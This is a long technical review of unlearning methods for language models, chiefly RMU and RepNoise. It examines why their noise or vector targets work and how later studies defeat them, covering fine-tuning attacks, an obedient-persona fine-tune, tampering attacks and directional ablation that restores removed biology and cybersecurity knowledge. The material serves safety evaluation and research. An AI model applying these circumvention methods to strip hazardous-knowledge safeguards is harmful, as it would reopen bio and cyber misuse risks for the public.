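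It is less clear why RNA works. Dang and colleagues prove that the probability of an RNA model rejecting a trigger's effect rises with the amount of noise, though it never exceeds one half. The proof assumes that the finished model's activations contain random noise, but training toward noisy targets does not produce such a model. As with a target vector redrawn at every step, the loss on average pulls activations toward the mean of the targets, which here is the clean activation. The benefit presumably comes from randomness in individual training steps. For instance, the optimizer they used takes smaller steps when gradients are noisy, which may keep the model from associating trigger words so strongly with the target.

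RNA helped RMU and its relatives very little when Dang and colleagues inserted phrases of two to sixteen words instead of a single term. RNA models also recovered forgotten knowledge faster during fine-tuning.

Methods that train on a model's outputs have the same weakness. Dang and colleagues tested six versions of preference optimization, which directly lowers the probability of hazardous text. Accuracy on the altered questions ranged from 24.9% to 43.2%, below all three methods in the table. These models also became less sensitive to noise at layer 8, which suggests that training on outputs can disturb internal activations similarly.

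### Replacing the random vector with a concept

If scrambling spreads to harmless prompts, the direction of the target should affect how the model behaves on them. The concept vectors in *Beyond forgetting* are a good test of this, and Dang and colleagues tried many besides truthfulness and refusal. For the capital-city vector, the classifier learned to distinguish prompts that named a country and asked for its capital from prompts that only named the country. The table gives results for Zephyr-7B, in percent.

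| Concept vector | What the test counts | Original | Random vector | Concept vector | WMDP with concept vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | Capitals given without being asked for | 24.6 | 11.2 | 69.0 | 27.4 |
| Negative to positive | Negative film reviews labeled positive | 13.3 | 16.8 | 44.9 | 26.5 |
| English to Japanese | Continuations of English text that contain Japanese | 0 | 0 | 50 | 25.1 |
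| Away from stereotypes | Stereotyped words chosen to fill a gap | 52.7 | 53.0 | 47.7 | 25.6 |

WMDP accuracy fell from 54.4% to between 25% and 27% with the random vectors in these comparisons. The concept vectors lowered accuracy about as much, and each also shifted the trait it represents. On Mistral-7B, the capital-city vector raised the share of capitals from 11.9% to 70.4%.

None of these test prompts is about weapons or hacking, and the retain loss is supposed to keep activations on unrelated text unchanged. The most likely explanation is that some of the added vector leaks into those activations anyway. A random vector probably leaks too, but with no recognizable effect. The leak may also partly explain why MMLU accuracy fell by three to five points with the vectors in the table.

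The capital-city vector lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy at giving antonyms without instructions from 6.1% to zero, although Dang and colleagues write that it left unrelated tasks unaffected. An antonym vector raised that accuracy to 39.0% but lowered the share of capitals from 24.6% to 8.4%. Each vector seems to push the model toward one kind of answer whether or not it suits the prompt.

Adding a truthfulness vector while the model runs, without any training, also raised its TruthfulQA scores, but WMDP and MMLU accuracy either stayed the same or fell together. The vector alone is therefore enough to change the trait, but selective forgetting requires training on the two sets of text.

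Dang and colleagues also used the truthfulness vector as the target in RMU itself, where the target replaces the original activation. Zephyr-7B's WMDP accuracy fell to 24.9%, but its score on one form of TruthfulQA rose only from 55.0% to 56.1%, compared with 62.3% when they added the vector to the activation. The difference could come from replacing the activation instead of adding to it, or from the vector's length, which was 6.5 in the RMU version and 14 in the other.

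Length may explain another result that at first seems to show that direction matters for forgetting. In a second method, the target is

h − c·⟨h, λ⟩·λ

where h is the original activation, λ is the concept vector and ⟨h, λ⟩ is the component of h along it. With c = 1, this would simply remove the concept. WMDP accuracy fell to 32.9% with the truthfulness vector but only to 50.2% with a random one. However, Dang and colleagues set c to 50 for truthfulness, which turns a component p into −49p. That is a long push in the opposite direction, not a removal. An activation usually has only a small component along a random direction, so even a large multiple of it gives a much shorter push.

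The target's direction can also affect how much general ability the model loses. Chen and colleagues normally build SRMU's target from a random pattern of +1 and −1 entries, which gave an MMLU accuracy of 57.1% and an average WMDP accuracy of 27.2%. Setting every entry to +1 gave a WMDP accuracy of 24.3%, but MMLU accuracy fell to 28.8%. With every entry set to −1, MMLU accuracy was 24.8%. The model had lost nearly all the ability MMLU measures, even though all three patterns have the same length before scaling.

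Chen and colleagues do not explain the collapse. It is hard to reconcile with how well RMU works, because RMU's u points in mostly the same direction as a vector of ones. When they drew the entries between 0 and 1, as RMU does, MMLU accuracy was 56.7%. Such a vector is about 40% shorter than a vector of ones, which may explain some of the difference if they left the scaling unchanged.

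## One fixed random vector compared with noise from a distribution

RMU moves activations on hazardous text toward a single point, while representation noising (RepNoise) moves them toward random points drawn from a distribution. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, designed RepNoise for attackers who have the weights and fine-tune them, a case that RMU's designers had set aside. In their main experiments, they try to keep Llama-2-7B-Chat, which normally refuses harmful requests, from learning to answer questions about crimes such as picking pockets.

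### The three parts of the RepNoise loss

RepNoise trains on pairs of texts. One text in each pair is a harmful question with a harmful answer, and the other is the same question with a refusal or another safe answer. Rosati and colleagues took 10,000 pairs from questions in BeaverTails, a large dataset of harmful questions and answers, and minimized

L = L_stability + a·L_noise − b·log L_ascent

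The stability loss is the ordinary training loss of a language model, measured on the safe answers, and is low when the model gives each next token a high probability. The ascent loss is the same quantity measured on the harmful answers. Training raises it because of the minus sign, which makes harmful answers less likely. The logarithm is there because this loss can grow very large. The noise loss measures how much the activations on harmful answers differ from a set of Gaussian samples with mean zero and variance one in every entry.

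RepNoise computes the noise loss at every layer, on the MLP block's output before the model adds it to the residual stream. Rosati and colleagues chose this point because activations after the addition are similar from one layer to the next. The ascent loss also covers every layer. To get a prediction from a middle layer, RepNoise applies the model's final output matrix directly to that layer's activations.

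A mask excludes the question's tokens from the noise and ascent losses, because the model has to understand a harmful question to refuse it. RMU has no such mask and scrambles the model's activations on every token of a hazardous text.

The paper is inconsistent about which of the weights a and b is 1 and which is 0.001. The main formula applies the smaller weight to the ascent loss, but the pseudocode applies it to the noise loss.

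| | RMU | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|
| Target for hazardous text | One fixed point, c·u | A Gaussian distribution centered on zero |
| Measure of distance | Squared error for each token | Maximum mean discrepancy between two sets |
| Layers with a loss | One | All |
| Loss on the model's outputs | None | Raises the loss on harmful answers, lowers it on safe ones |
| Intended setting | Private weights | Published or stolen weights |

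### How maximum mean discrepancy compares two sets

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how different two distributions are, using only samples from each. It starts from a similarity score for two points, called a kernel. With a Gaussian kernel of width σ, the score is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical points and approaches 0 as they move apart. Write a and a′ for two activations, and z and z′ for two Gaussian samples. Then

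MMD² = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(z, z′) − 2 · mean k(a, z)

The first term penalizes activations for crowding together, and the last term rewards them for being close to the samples. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

A short calculation shows that a collapsed set of activations cannot satisfy this loss. Suppose every activation sits at the origin, which is the best single point available. The activations are then identical, so the first term is 1. In a space with many dimensions d, a Gaussian sample has a squared length of about d, and two samples are about 2d apart in squared distance. If the kernel's width is √d, the average similarity between two samples is e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, and between a sample and the origin it is e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.61. So

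MMD² ≈ 1 + 0.37 − 2 × 0.61 = 0.15

The activations can lower this further only by spreading out. RepNoise uses several kernel widths because a kernel that is far too narrow or wide is barely sensitive to differences.

In practice the estimate is rough, because Rosati and colleagues trained with batches of eight and each activation in this model has 4,096 entries. They suspect that pushing such large activations toward noise at every layer is one reason the method is so sensitive to its settings.

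### Why a redrawn vector does not produce noise

Drawing a new random vector at every step would not make RMU produce the same cloud. Squared error compares each activation with one target, so a target that keeps changing pulls activations toward the average of all the targets. Redrawing therefore changes the point the activations move toward and adds some jitter, but it does not train them to spread out.

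Unlearning failed for this reason when Dang and colleagues added a new random vector to the original activation at each step. They describe the effect differently, as successive pushes in nearly perpendicular directions that undo one another. The average of n perpendicular vectors of equal length is 1/√n times as long as each vector, so over 100 steps the average push would be a tenth as long as a single push.

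RepNoise also draws new samples at each step, but it does not assign any of them to a particular activation. It uses them only to represent the distribution that the activations as a whole should match, and that distribution is the same at every step.

### Designs between a point and a cloud

Several other targets combine features of both methods. The table shows where squared error would settle for each, if training fully succeeded.

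| Target for each token of a hazardous text | Where the activation ends up | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| c·u, drawn once | c·u | Nothing |
| c·u with positive entries, redrawn | A point about 0.87c from the origin | Nothing |
| Centered noise, redrawn | The origin | Nothing |
| Original activation plus a fixed vector | The original activation, shifted | The whole text so far |
| Original activation plus centered noise, redrawn | The original activation | The whole text so far |
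| A separate fixed random vector for each word in the vocabulary | That word's vector | The word, but not its context |

With one vector per word, "poliovirus" would produce the same activation in every sentence. The activations would no longer all be alike, but they would lose everything the earlier layers had computed from the surrounding text. Later layers could still distinguish the words and might reconstruct some of the meaning from them, though their inputs would be unlike any from training.

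Giving each training text its own fixed random offset would be less likely to work. The model could memorize the offsets for those texts, but a new text would contain no information about its offset. The best prediction would again be the mean, which is zero for centered noise.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), a method for protecting published models. Its first stage, Random Mapping, similarly pushes activations on hazardous text toward random vectors at each layer. According to Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, it does so by maximizing the cosine similarity between the two. This loss depends only on an activation's direction, so there is no length c to tune.

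Random Mapping brings accuracy on the WMDP biology questions close to chance. That would be hard to explain if it drew unrelated vectors, centered on zero, at every step, because their average cosine similarity with any activation would be zero and the loss would not favor any direction. The vectors presumably either depend on something in the text or share a common direction.

### Whether noise removes more information

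Intuitively, noise should destroy more information than a fixed vector. Rosati and colleagues make a formal argument for RepNoise along these lines. They want to minimize the mutual information I(X; Z) between a harmful text X and its activations Z, and they point out that it would be zero if Z followed the same Gaussian distribution for every text.

This is true, but MMD does not test it. A language model normally produces the same activations each time it processes a given text, so the distribution of Z for that text is a single point, even if the activations of many texts together look Gaussian. MMD compares only the pooled activations of many texts with the samples.

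A pooled set of activations can match the Gaussian perfectly without losing any information. Suppose the activations already follow a standard Gaussian distribution and a layer rotates them all in the same way. The rotated activations follow the same distribution, so MMD is zero, but anyone who knows the rotation can reverse it and recover the original activations. By contrast, if RMU moved every activation exactly to c·u, Z would be the same for every text and I(X; Z) would be zero. In practice, RMU only gets activations close to c·u, and the small remaining differences can still carry information.

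A model can also fail at WMDP while its activations keep all their information. Dang and colleagues' fixed added vector shows this most clearly. If training reached its target exactly, subtracting the vector would recover the original activation, yet WMDP accuracy still falls almost to guessing. If the vector is perpendicular to the original activation, the cosine similarity of 0.11 mentioned earlier means the vector is about nine times as long. After the next block rescales its input, the original activation therefore makes up only a small part of what the block receives.

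Rosati and colleagues also checked how much information RepNoise removes. They trained linear probes on the average activations from 15,000 question-answer pairs to predict whether an answer was harmful. For the version of RepNoise in their main results, the probes' accuracy, averaged over layers, was only 0.3 percentage points lower than for the original model, a difference that could be due to chance. An earlier version with different weights clearly lowered the probes' accuracy but resisted fine-tuning much less well. After the same strong attack, its harmfulness score was 0.65, compared with 0.12 for the main version (0 is harmless and 1 is harmful).

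This kind of probe can only test whether harmful answers can be told apart from safe ones, which is little evidence of whether the model still has the knowledge to write them. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that RepNoise works by removing information from activations.

The argument that less information makes fine-tuning slower is also uncertain. Rosati and colleagues model fine-tuning as a path through the space of possible weights and conclude that larger gradients make it less likely to reach harmful weights, but they leave out a term that they acknowledge could matter a great deal. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for plain gradient descent, where small gradients slow an attacker down. However, its proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum, which language models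 do not have.

### What RepNoise achieved in its first tests

Rosati and colleagues attacked their models by fine-tuning them on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions and answers, at three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. A classifier then scored the models' answers to new questions. Before the attacks, the original Llama-2-7B-Chat and the RepNoise version both scored 0.05. After fine-tuning on 10,000 examples at the lowest learning rate, the original scored 0.74 and the RepNoise version 0.12. Across all six attacks, the original scored between 0.47 and 0.74, and the RepNoise version scored at most 0.13.

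The defense had little effect on general ability. MMLU accuracy fell from 46% to 45%, and the model learned several harmless tasks as well as before. But the model became more cautious, fully answering 71% of harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, such as what a bomb is, down from 88%.

At three other learning rates, the RepNoise version scored 0.00 after the attack because its text had become incoherent, so a low score does not always mean that the model refused.

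In the main experiment, the defender trained on the same questions that the attacker later used. This overlap mattered little within BeaverTails. When Rosati and colleagues gave the defender and the attacker separate sets of 5,000 questions, the score stayed between 0.08 and 0.12. But an attack with 100 questions from HEX-PHI, a different dataset of harmful requests, raised it to 0.74. After they added 230 other HEX-PHI questions to the defense, the same attack reached only 0.01. RepNoise therefore seems to protect against little beyond the kind of text the defender trained on, which is a serious weakness when the attacker chooses the data.

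Removing one loss at a time shows how much the noise contributes. The table gives harmfulness scores after attacks of increasing strength.

| Version | 1,000 examples, low learning rate | 1,000 examples, high learning rate | 10,000 examples, high learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Without the noise loss | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Without the ascent loss | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

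Moving activations toward Gaussian noise gave no protection by itself, and under the weakest attack it did worse than no defense. Rosati and colleagues suggest that the noise loss alone may make the activations more compact and so easier to learn from. Lowering the probability of harmful answers was enough to protect against the weakest attack, but only combining it with the noise loss protected against the strongest.

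The choice of layers also mattered. With the first ten or so layers frozen during RepNoise, the attacked model scored 0.72 or 0.73, about the same as an undefended model after the stronger attacks. Freezing layers 20 to 31 made almost no difference. RMU also changes early layers in Zephyr-7B, but only three of them.

### What later tests found

Rosati and colleagues reported that small changes could break their defense. With two other random seeds, the score after the strongest attack in the table was 0.75 and 0.77. Doubling the defense's learning rate raised the score to 0.74, and running the defense for two passes over the data instead of one raised it to 0.78. Raising the attacker's learning rate to 3 × 10⁻⁴, almost four times the highest rate in the main experiment, also broke the best version of the defense, with a score of 0.74.

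Qi and colleagues then attacked the released RepNoise model within the limits its designers had set. The original attack code presented the training examples in the same order every time. The researchers kept the code, data and learning rates, but shuffled the examples and repeated each attack with five random seeds. At the two higher learning rates, the most successful runs made the model almost as harmful as the undefended one, and an attacker can keep trying until one run succeeds. The original low scores were within the range they observed, so the first experiment was reproducible but unrepresentative.

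They also repeated the attacks with a widely used training library instead of Rosati and colleagues' code. These attacks succeeded more consistently, and RepNoise gave essentially no protection.

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 100 examples with no harmful questions. One set had the model adopt a new, obedient persona, and another contained ordinary instructions and answers. Either set alone largely restored the model's willingness to answer harmful questions. Since the examples did not contain the harmful information, the model must have kept it.

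Rosati and colleagues had run similar tests and counted them as successes for RepNoise. On a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5, training on ten examples of the obedient persona raised the original model's score from 1.0 to 4.2 and a RepNoise model's from 1.0 to 3.4, a smaller but still large increase. After training on ordinary instruction data, the RepNoise model was slightly more harmful than the original, at 2.1 compared with 1.7.

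To test how long the protection lasts, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned a RepNoise version of Llama-2-7B on harmful examples, using a low-rank adapter, and measured the percentage of answers that a moderation model flagged as harmful. It was 13% after five passes over the data and 16% after 20, then rose to 43% after 50 and 56% after 100. The learning rate had a more abrupt effect, with the percentage rising from 10% at 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 55% at twice that rate.

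These results suggest that RepNoise can delay an attack considerably under some settings, but that an attacker who tries a few others will probably succeed. Resistance to fine-tuning was supposed to be RepNoise's advantage over RMU, so this weakness matters more than it would in a method not designed for it.

### Both methods on the same questions

The experiments above do not compare RepNoise with RMU, and harmfulness scores do not measure WMDP accuracy. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested both methods under the same conditions in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with 1,600 passages from the WMDP biology forget set and up to 1,600 from Wikitext. They saved eight versions of the model during each training run and selected the one that best balanced forgetting and general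 ability.

They then tried 11 attacks on each model. Five changed only the prompt, and the other six changed the model itself by disturbing its activations, deleting some of its weights or fine-tuning it briefly. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the most successful attack of each type.

| Model | WMDP biology | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
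| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 59 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 59 |

RMU removed slightly more knowledge than RepNoise for the same drop in MMLU. It was also more resistant to tampering, which recovered (57 − 26) / (70 − 26) ≈ 70% of the lost accuracy from the RMU model and (65 − 29) / (70 − 29) ≈ 88% from the RepNoise model. But RepNoise was more resistant to prompts, with the best attack recovering only 2% of the lost accuracy, compared with 18% for RMU.

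An eight-point difference after tampering is too large to be explained by the choice of questions, but it comes from a single selected model for each method. RepNoise may also have been at a disadvantage. It relies on pairs of harmful and safe answers to the same question, which biology papers don't provide. It also needs careful tuning, and Che and colleagues selected the models for unlearning performance rather than resistance to fine-tuning. However, Rosati worked on this study, which makes a careless implementation of RepNoise less likely.

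Comparing RepNoise with RMU cannot isolate the effect of the target, because RepNoise also trains every layer and lowers the probability of the hazardous text. A cleaner experiment would keep RMU's layers and retain loss and replace only the squared error with MMD. In Che and colleagues' results, though, RepNoise, which has a Gaussian target, regained more of the lost accuracy than RMU, which pushes the activations of a single layer toward one fixed vector.

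## How much knowledge returns when the added vector is removed

RMU did well on the first tests of a model's activations rather than its answers. Li and colleagues trained a linear probe at every layer on half of the WMDP questions and tested it on the other half. The probe scores each of the four options by taking a weighted sum of the activation's entries, with learned weights, and adding a constant. It then picks the option with the highest score. Accuracy was only slightly above guessing, for both subjects and for models of different sizes. Li and colleagues concluded that RMU "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially".

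Łucki and colleagues got a similar result with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to an earlier layer's activations to show which answer the model would choose if it stopped there. In the original Zephyr-7B, correct biology answers became readable at layer 19, and the best layer reached 66.2% accuracy. In the RMU version, the best layer reached 31.8%, compared with 29.9% for the model's actual answers. This small difference may be luck, because the best of 32 layers will usually score a little above the rest by chance.

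Refusal training did much worse on this test. Łucki and colleagues trained another copy of Zephyr-7B to refuse questions about hazardous biology. Its accuracy fell to 27.9%, but early decoding still recovered the right answer to 48.2% of the questions. That model apparently computes many answers in its middle layers and suppresses them near the end, whereas the RMU version shows almost no sign of the answers at any layer.

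### Why probes can miss knowledge in the weights

Probes and early decoding read only activations, which contain an answer only after the model's layers have retrieved it. In the original model, early decoding can't read answers until layer 19. RMU scrambles activations at layer 7, where there is little to find in either model. By layer 19, the RMU model has processed the scrambled activations through twelve more layers. Its later layers may store a fact exactly as before but never receive the activation needed to retrieve it.

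The added vector does not defeat a linear probe directly. Suppose RMU only added a fixed vector v to each activation a. A probe with weights w and constant b would then compute

w·(a + v) + b = w·a + (b + w·v)

The added vector is the same for every question, so a newly trained probe could cancel it by adjusting its bias term. The damage comes in the next layer, where rescaling leaves little of the original activation.

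A successful probe is therefore stronger evidence than a failed one. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), which studies memorized passages, treats a probe's success as a lower bound on how much information the activations contain. In its experiments, RMU changed the model's output but left a trace of memorization that a probe could detect.

In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) tested unlearning methods on small models. To control what the models knew, he taught them the birth cities of 108 fictional people, then tried to make them forget 48 of these facts. For comparison, he trained models that never saw those 48 facts. He also built models that certainly still held them, by freezing the lower layers and unlearning only in the upper ones.

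Kaleem found that probes could distinguish models with frozen layers from models that had never learned the facts. He measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen fact scores higher in one model than in the other, where 0.5 means no difference. At the last layer of Qwen3-0.6B, the AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.88. For the RMU version of the same model it was 0.50, and the probes named the right city about 10% of the time, no more often than in a model that had never been taught it. But when Kaleem retrained the RMU version on half of the forgotten facts, it recovered the other half much faster than a never-taught model could learn them, so it still held a kind of hidden knowledge that the probes had missed.

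Early decoding picked up a partial trace in this RMU model, with an AUROC of 0.76, but not in Zephyr-7B. Among other differences between the two cases, Kaleem applied RMU three quarters of the way through the network and scrambled only the last token of the question and the answer. The result comes from one small model because he could not get RMU to work on GPT-2 Small without damaging it too much.

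His comparison also showed a sign of unlearning that can be detected from the model's output probabilities alone. The RMU version gave the correct city a log-probability about 8 units lower than the never-taught model did, making it roughly 3,000 times less likely. This shows that someone has altered the model, but not that the fact is still there, because scrambling could make every city unlikely after a forgotten person's name, including the correct one.

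### The vector at layer 8

Arditi and Chughtai (2024) looked for the added vector by running hazardous prompts through Zephyr-7B and its released RMU version and comparing the activations at the last token of each prompt. The two models' activations suddenly diverged at the start of layer 8, where RMU applies its loss, and the RMU version's activations also became much longer there.

To estimate the vector, they averaged the activations of each model over many hazardous prompts and subtracted one average from the other:

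û ∝ mean(a_RMU) − mean(a_original)

This is called a difference in means. Averaging removes most of what is particular to each prompt and leaves what RMU adds to all of them. Biology and cybersecurity have separate estimates because RMU had a separate target for each.

Directional ablation then removes from an activation its component along û, scaled to length 1:

a → a − (a·û)û

If RMU had turned an original activation h into h + s·û, ablation would remove the added vector whatever its length s. It would also remove the small component of h along û and leave the rest of h unchanged.

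After Arditi and Chughtai removed both directions, the RMU version wrote coherent text again, and its activations were similar in length to the original model's. Removing the directions recovered about 71% of the lost accuracy on biology and 45% on cybersecurity.

In one example, ablating the added vector restored coherence but not knowledge. Asked for a mutation that makes influenza resistant to a common antiviral drug, the original model named one, while the RMU model produced the word "The" followed by blank lines. After ablation, the RMU model replied in a fluent sentence that no such mutation was known.

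### Shallow and deep unlearning

Arditi and Chughtai used "shallow unlearning" for the accuracy loss that ablation reverses and "deep unlearning" for the loss that remains. By this measure, most of the loss on biology was shallow, while slightly more than half of the loss on cybersecurity was deep.

They suggested a possible reason why ablation doesn't restore all the knowledge. Each neuron in an MLP block has input weights, which determine when it becomes active, and output weights, which determine what it then adds to the residual stream. RMU's code changes only the output weights. A neuron that responds to text about viruses may once have added something useful for answering questions about them. If RMU retrains it to add the target vector instead, ablation can remove that vector but cannot bring back the neuron's earlier contribution. Their preliminary experiments on this idea were inconclusive.

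RMU's loss gives some reason to expect such damage. Split an activation a into its component along u and the rest, a⊥, which is perpendicular to u. Then

‖a − c·u‖² = (a·u − c)² + ‖a⊥‖²

The first term trains the model to write a vector of length c along u, and the second trains it to erase everything else. Ablation undoes only the effect of the first term. It is unclear how much the second term achieves in practice, because the MLP blocks would have to cancel content that differs from token to token.

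Łucki and colleagues estimated and removed a separate direction for each layer, which raised biology accuracy to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's 64.4%. In the overall biology score, they therefore found no loss of knowledge beyond what the added vector caused. When they removed a single direction at all layers, as Arditi and Chughtai had done, accuracy reached 54.2%. On cybersecurity, layer-by-layer ablation raised accuracy from 27.7% to 41.6%, recovering 93% of the loss from the original 42.6%. MMLU accuracy was 57.1% before ablation and 57.3% after, so removing these directions did no visible harm to other knowledge.

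Ablation at layers 5, 6 and 7, the three that RMU changes, was enough to fully recover biology knowledge. Ablation at layer 7 alone gave 56.7%. Each edited layer seems to add its own disturbance, and one direction does not capture them all. The prompts may also have mattered, because Łucki and colleagues estimated their directions from multiple-choice questions, the same format as the benchmark.

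These results weaken the explanation based on repurposed neurons. If the edited neurons no longer contributed what the model needed to answer these questions, removing a few directions should not have restored its accuracy. However, the ablated model could have matched the original's accuracy while getting different questions right.

Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, provide separate evidence. They replaced the activations at one layer of Zephyr's RMU version with the original model's, then ran the remaining RMU layers as usual. When they did this just after the first of the three edited layers, accuracy on 100 biology questions rose to the original model's level, even though the other two edited layers still ran. Those two layers apparently do not scramble intact activations. They also seem to have lost little that the questions require, although with only 100 questions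 the margin of error is around ten percentage points.

Replacing activations with the original model's is weaker evidence about stored knowledge than ablation because, as Sharma and Trivedi point out, the original model may supply the missing knowledge itself. They report that a direction computed from the unlearned model alone also recovers part of the lost accuracy.

Łucki and colleagues had tested the same possibility. They estimated directions by comparing the RMU version's activations on hazardous and harmless texts, without using the original model. Biology accuracy rose to 52.5% with Wikipedia articles as the harmless texts and 54.6% with MMLU questions, recovering 66% and 72% of the lost accuracy. However, MMLU accuracy fell to 52.4% and 53.7%. The estimated directions probably included some of the ordinary difference between biology and other subjects.

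### How the disturbance spreads through a prompt

In one example, Łucki and colleagues show where in a prompt the vector appears by giving the RMU model a question about transferring a virulence factor between microbes. The activations at layer 7 looked normal until the token "vir" in "virulence". From that token on, almost all tokens' activations pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities above 0.8. The exceptions were mainly formatting tokens near the end. In the original model, the same tokens had clearly different activations.

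By the later layers, the similarity had fallen to about 0.3 for all tokens, both before and after "vir". If RMU had moved every activation exactly to the target, the tokens after "vir" would have stayed identical through the last layer. The small differences left at layer 7 must therefore have grown in later layers. Ablation removes what the tokens have in common and leaves these differences, which may help explain why it works.

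### Results on Gemma and Llama

Ablation also recovers much of the lost accuracy in two other model families. The table shows WMDP biology accuracy in percent and the share recovered, which is calculated from those accuracies.

| Model and ablation | Original | After RMU | After ablation | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, one direction for all layers | 64.4 | 29.9 | 54.2 | 70% |
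| Zephyr-7B, one direction per layer | 64.4 | 29.9 | 64.7 | 101% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.8 | 25.6 | 50.6 | 75% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 73.2 | 28.0 | 53.9 | 57% |

The Gemma result comes from *Fantastic Directions and Where to Find Them* (duahaulaplanh, 2026), a post based on an undergraduate thesis. The post reports recovery rates of 74.2% for biology and 65.8% for cybersecurity, which differ slightly from those implied by the published accuracies. As a control, duahaulaplanh removed random directions perpendicular to the estimated one. Biology accuracy stayed between 25% and 26%, so the recovery depends on which direction is removed.

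RMU did more general damage to this model than to Zephyr-7B. MMLU accuracy fell from 49.7% to 43.4%, and ablation raised it to 47.3%, so some of the gain on biology may reflect a general improvement. The recovered share for cybersecurity is also sensitive to small errors, because RMU lowered accuracy there by only about eight percentage points. An error of one point in the final accuracy would change the recovered share by about twelve percentage points.

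The same post uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into more interpretable features, to examine what the vector is built from. In the original model, the features most closely related to the vector concerned general topics such as programming and statistics. In the RMU version, they included infectious diseases and medical imaging. This would be expected if RMU makes the model's existing detectors for a subject trigger the added vector, but the result does not show whether those detectors still function as they did before.

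The experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct also tested whether RMU works through refusal. Earlier research found that models' refusals often depend on a single direction in their activations. In a model trained with a variant of RMU, removing that direction cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to zero, but WMDP accuracy did not recover. Removing the direction estimated from hazardous biology prompts recovered 61% of the lost accuracy in the same model. So at least in this variant, refusal and unlearning are separate mechanisms. The result was inconclusive for standard RMU, because removing the refusal direction only partly stopped that model from refusing.

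### Whether biology and cybersecurity share a mechanism

In Gemma, the directions estimated for biology and cybersecurity had a cosine similarity above 0.8 at many layers. From this, duahaulaplanh inferred that the model relies on a single mechanism for both subjects. But the directions would be similar anyway because of how RMU draws its vectors. All their entries are positive, so two independent draws have a cosine similarity of about 3/4.

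The way the directions are estimated can account for the rest. A difference in means contains the target minus the average original activation. Call that average h, and suppose that it is the same for both subjects and perpendicular to both targets. The two estimates are then c·u₁ − h and c·u₂ − h, and

cosine = (0.75c² + ‖h‖²) / (c² + ‖h‖²)

If h is half as long as the targets, the similarity is exactly 0.8. So if the Gemma model's vectors were drawn in the usual way, only similarities well above 0.8 would be evidence of a shared mechanism.

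For the main result, duahaulaplanh averaged the two directions and removed the average, which worked for both subjects. This would also happen if the two vectors were drawn independently. The average of two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.75 has a cosine of about 0.94 with each of them, so removing it leaves 35% of each vector's length.

Removing one subject's direction and testing the other subject is more informative. Removing the cybersecurity direction recovered 69% of the lost biology accuracy, almost as much as the 73% recovered by removing biology's own direction. If the two vectors were drawn independently, removing the cybersecurity direction would leave about two thirds of the biology vector in place, so this result favors a shared mechanism. The reverse effect was much weaker. Removing the biology direction recovered 34% of the lost cybersecurity accuracy, compared with 85% for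 cybersecurity's own direction. Cybersecurity had little lost accuracy to recover, so whether the two subjects share a mechanism remains open.

### Correct letters with poor explanations

WMDP accuracy counts only the chosen letter. In the Llama-3 experiment, the models also answered in free text, and the researcher read their responses to questions whose answers had changed after ablation. The explanation supported the correct answer in 40% of these responses for RMU and 47% for the variant. The rest gave no support for the correct letter, contradicted it or made no sense.

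Poor explanations were also common on questions that the models had answered correctly all along, as the table shows.

| Answers checked | Explanation supports the answer | No support in the text | Contradictory or incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, changed after ablation | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| RMU, correct throughout | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| Variant, changed after ablation | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| Variant, correct throughout | 60% | 10% | 30% |

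The standard RMU model gave contradictory answers equally often in both groups, while the original Llama model gave them about 7% of the time. RMU therefore seems to have made the model worse at explaining its answers, even when those answers were still right. The samples were small, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

Guessing accounts for some of the unsupported answers. Suppose that the ablated model knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly among the four options on the rest. Its accuracy of 53.9% then implies

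k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.539

so k is about 39%. Lucky guesses would provide the other 15 percentage points, or 29% of all its correct answers. The original model, at 73.2%, would owe only about 12% of its correct answers to luck. This does not make the recovered share wrong, since guessing also inflates the accuracy before ablation. It does mean that many individual correct answers are not recovered facts.

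### What ablation can prove

Directional ablation gives the model no new facts, because it removes the same few directions for every question, and the researchers estimated those directions from average activations, not from the correct answers. When accuracy rises by 20 or 30 points across more than a thousand questions, that knowledge must already have been in the weights. By Deeb and Roger's definition, the unlearned weights still contain information about the answers.

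Accuracy that stays lost after an ablation does not prove that RMU deleted the knowledge, because the ablation may have missed part of the disturbance. On Zephyr-7B, ablating one direction left 30% of the lost biology accuracy unrestored, but ablating a direction for each layer restored all of it. The 43% that remained lost in Llama-3 could shrink in the same way. The loss called "deep" is whatever a particular ablation fails to restore, so its size does not yet show how much knowledge RMU erased.

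One of RMU's designers replied to Arditi and Chughtai that the original work had focused on models served through an interface. For that setting, the team had examined only probes and an automated search for adversarial prompts. Another team member later added that they had acknowledged in the paper that RMU was weak against people with access to the weights, and had included a fine-tuning experiment to demonstrate this.

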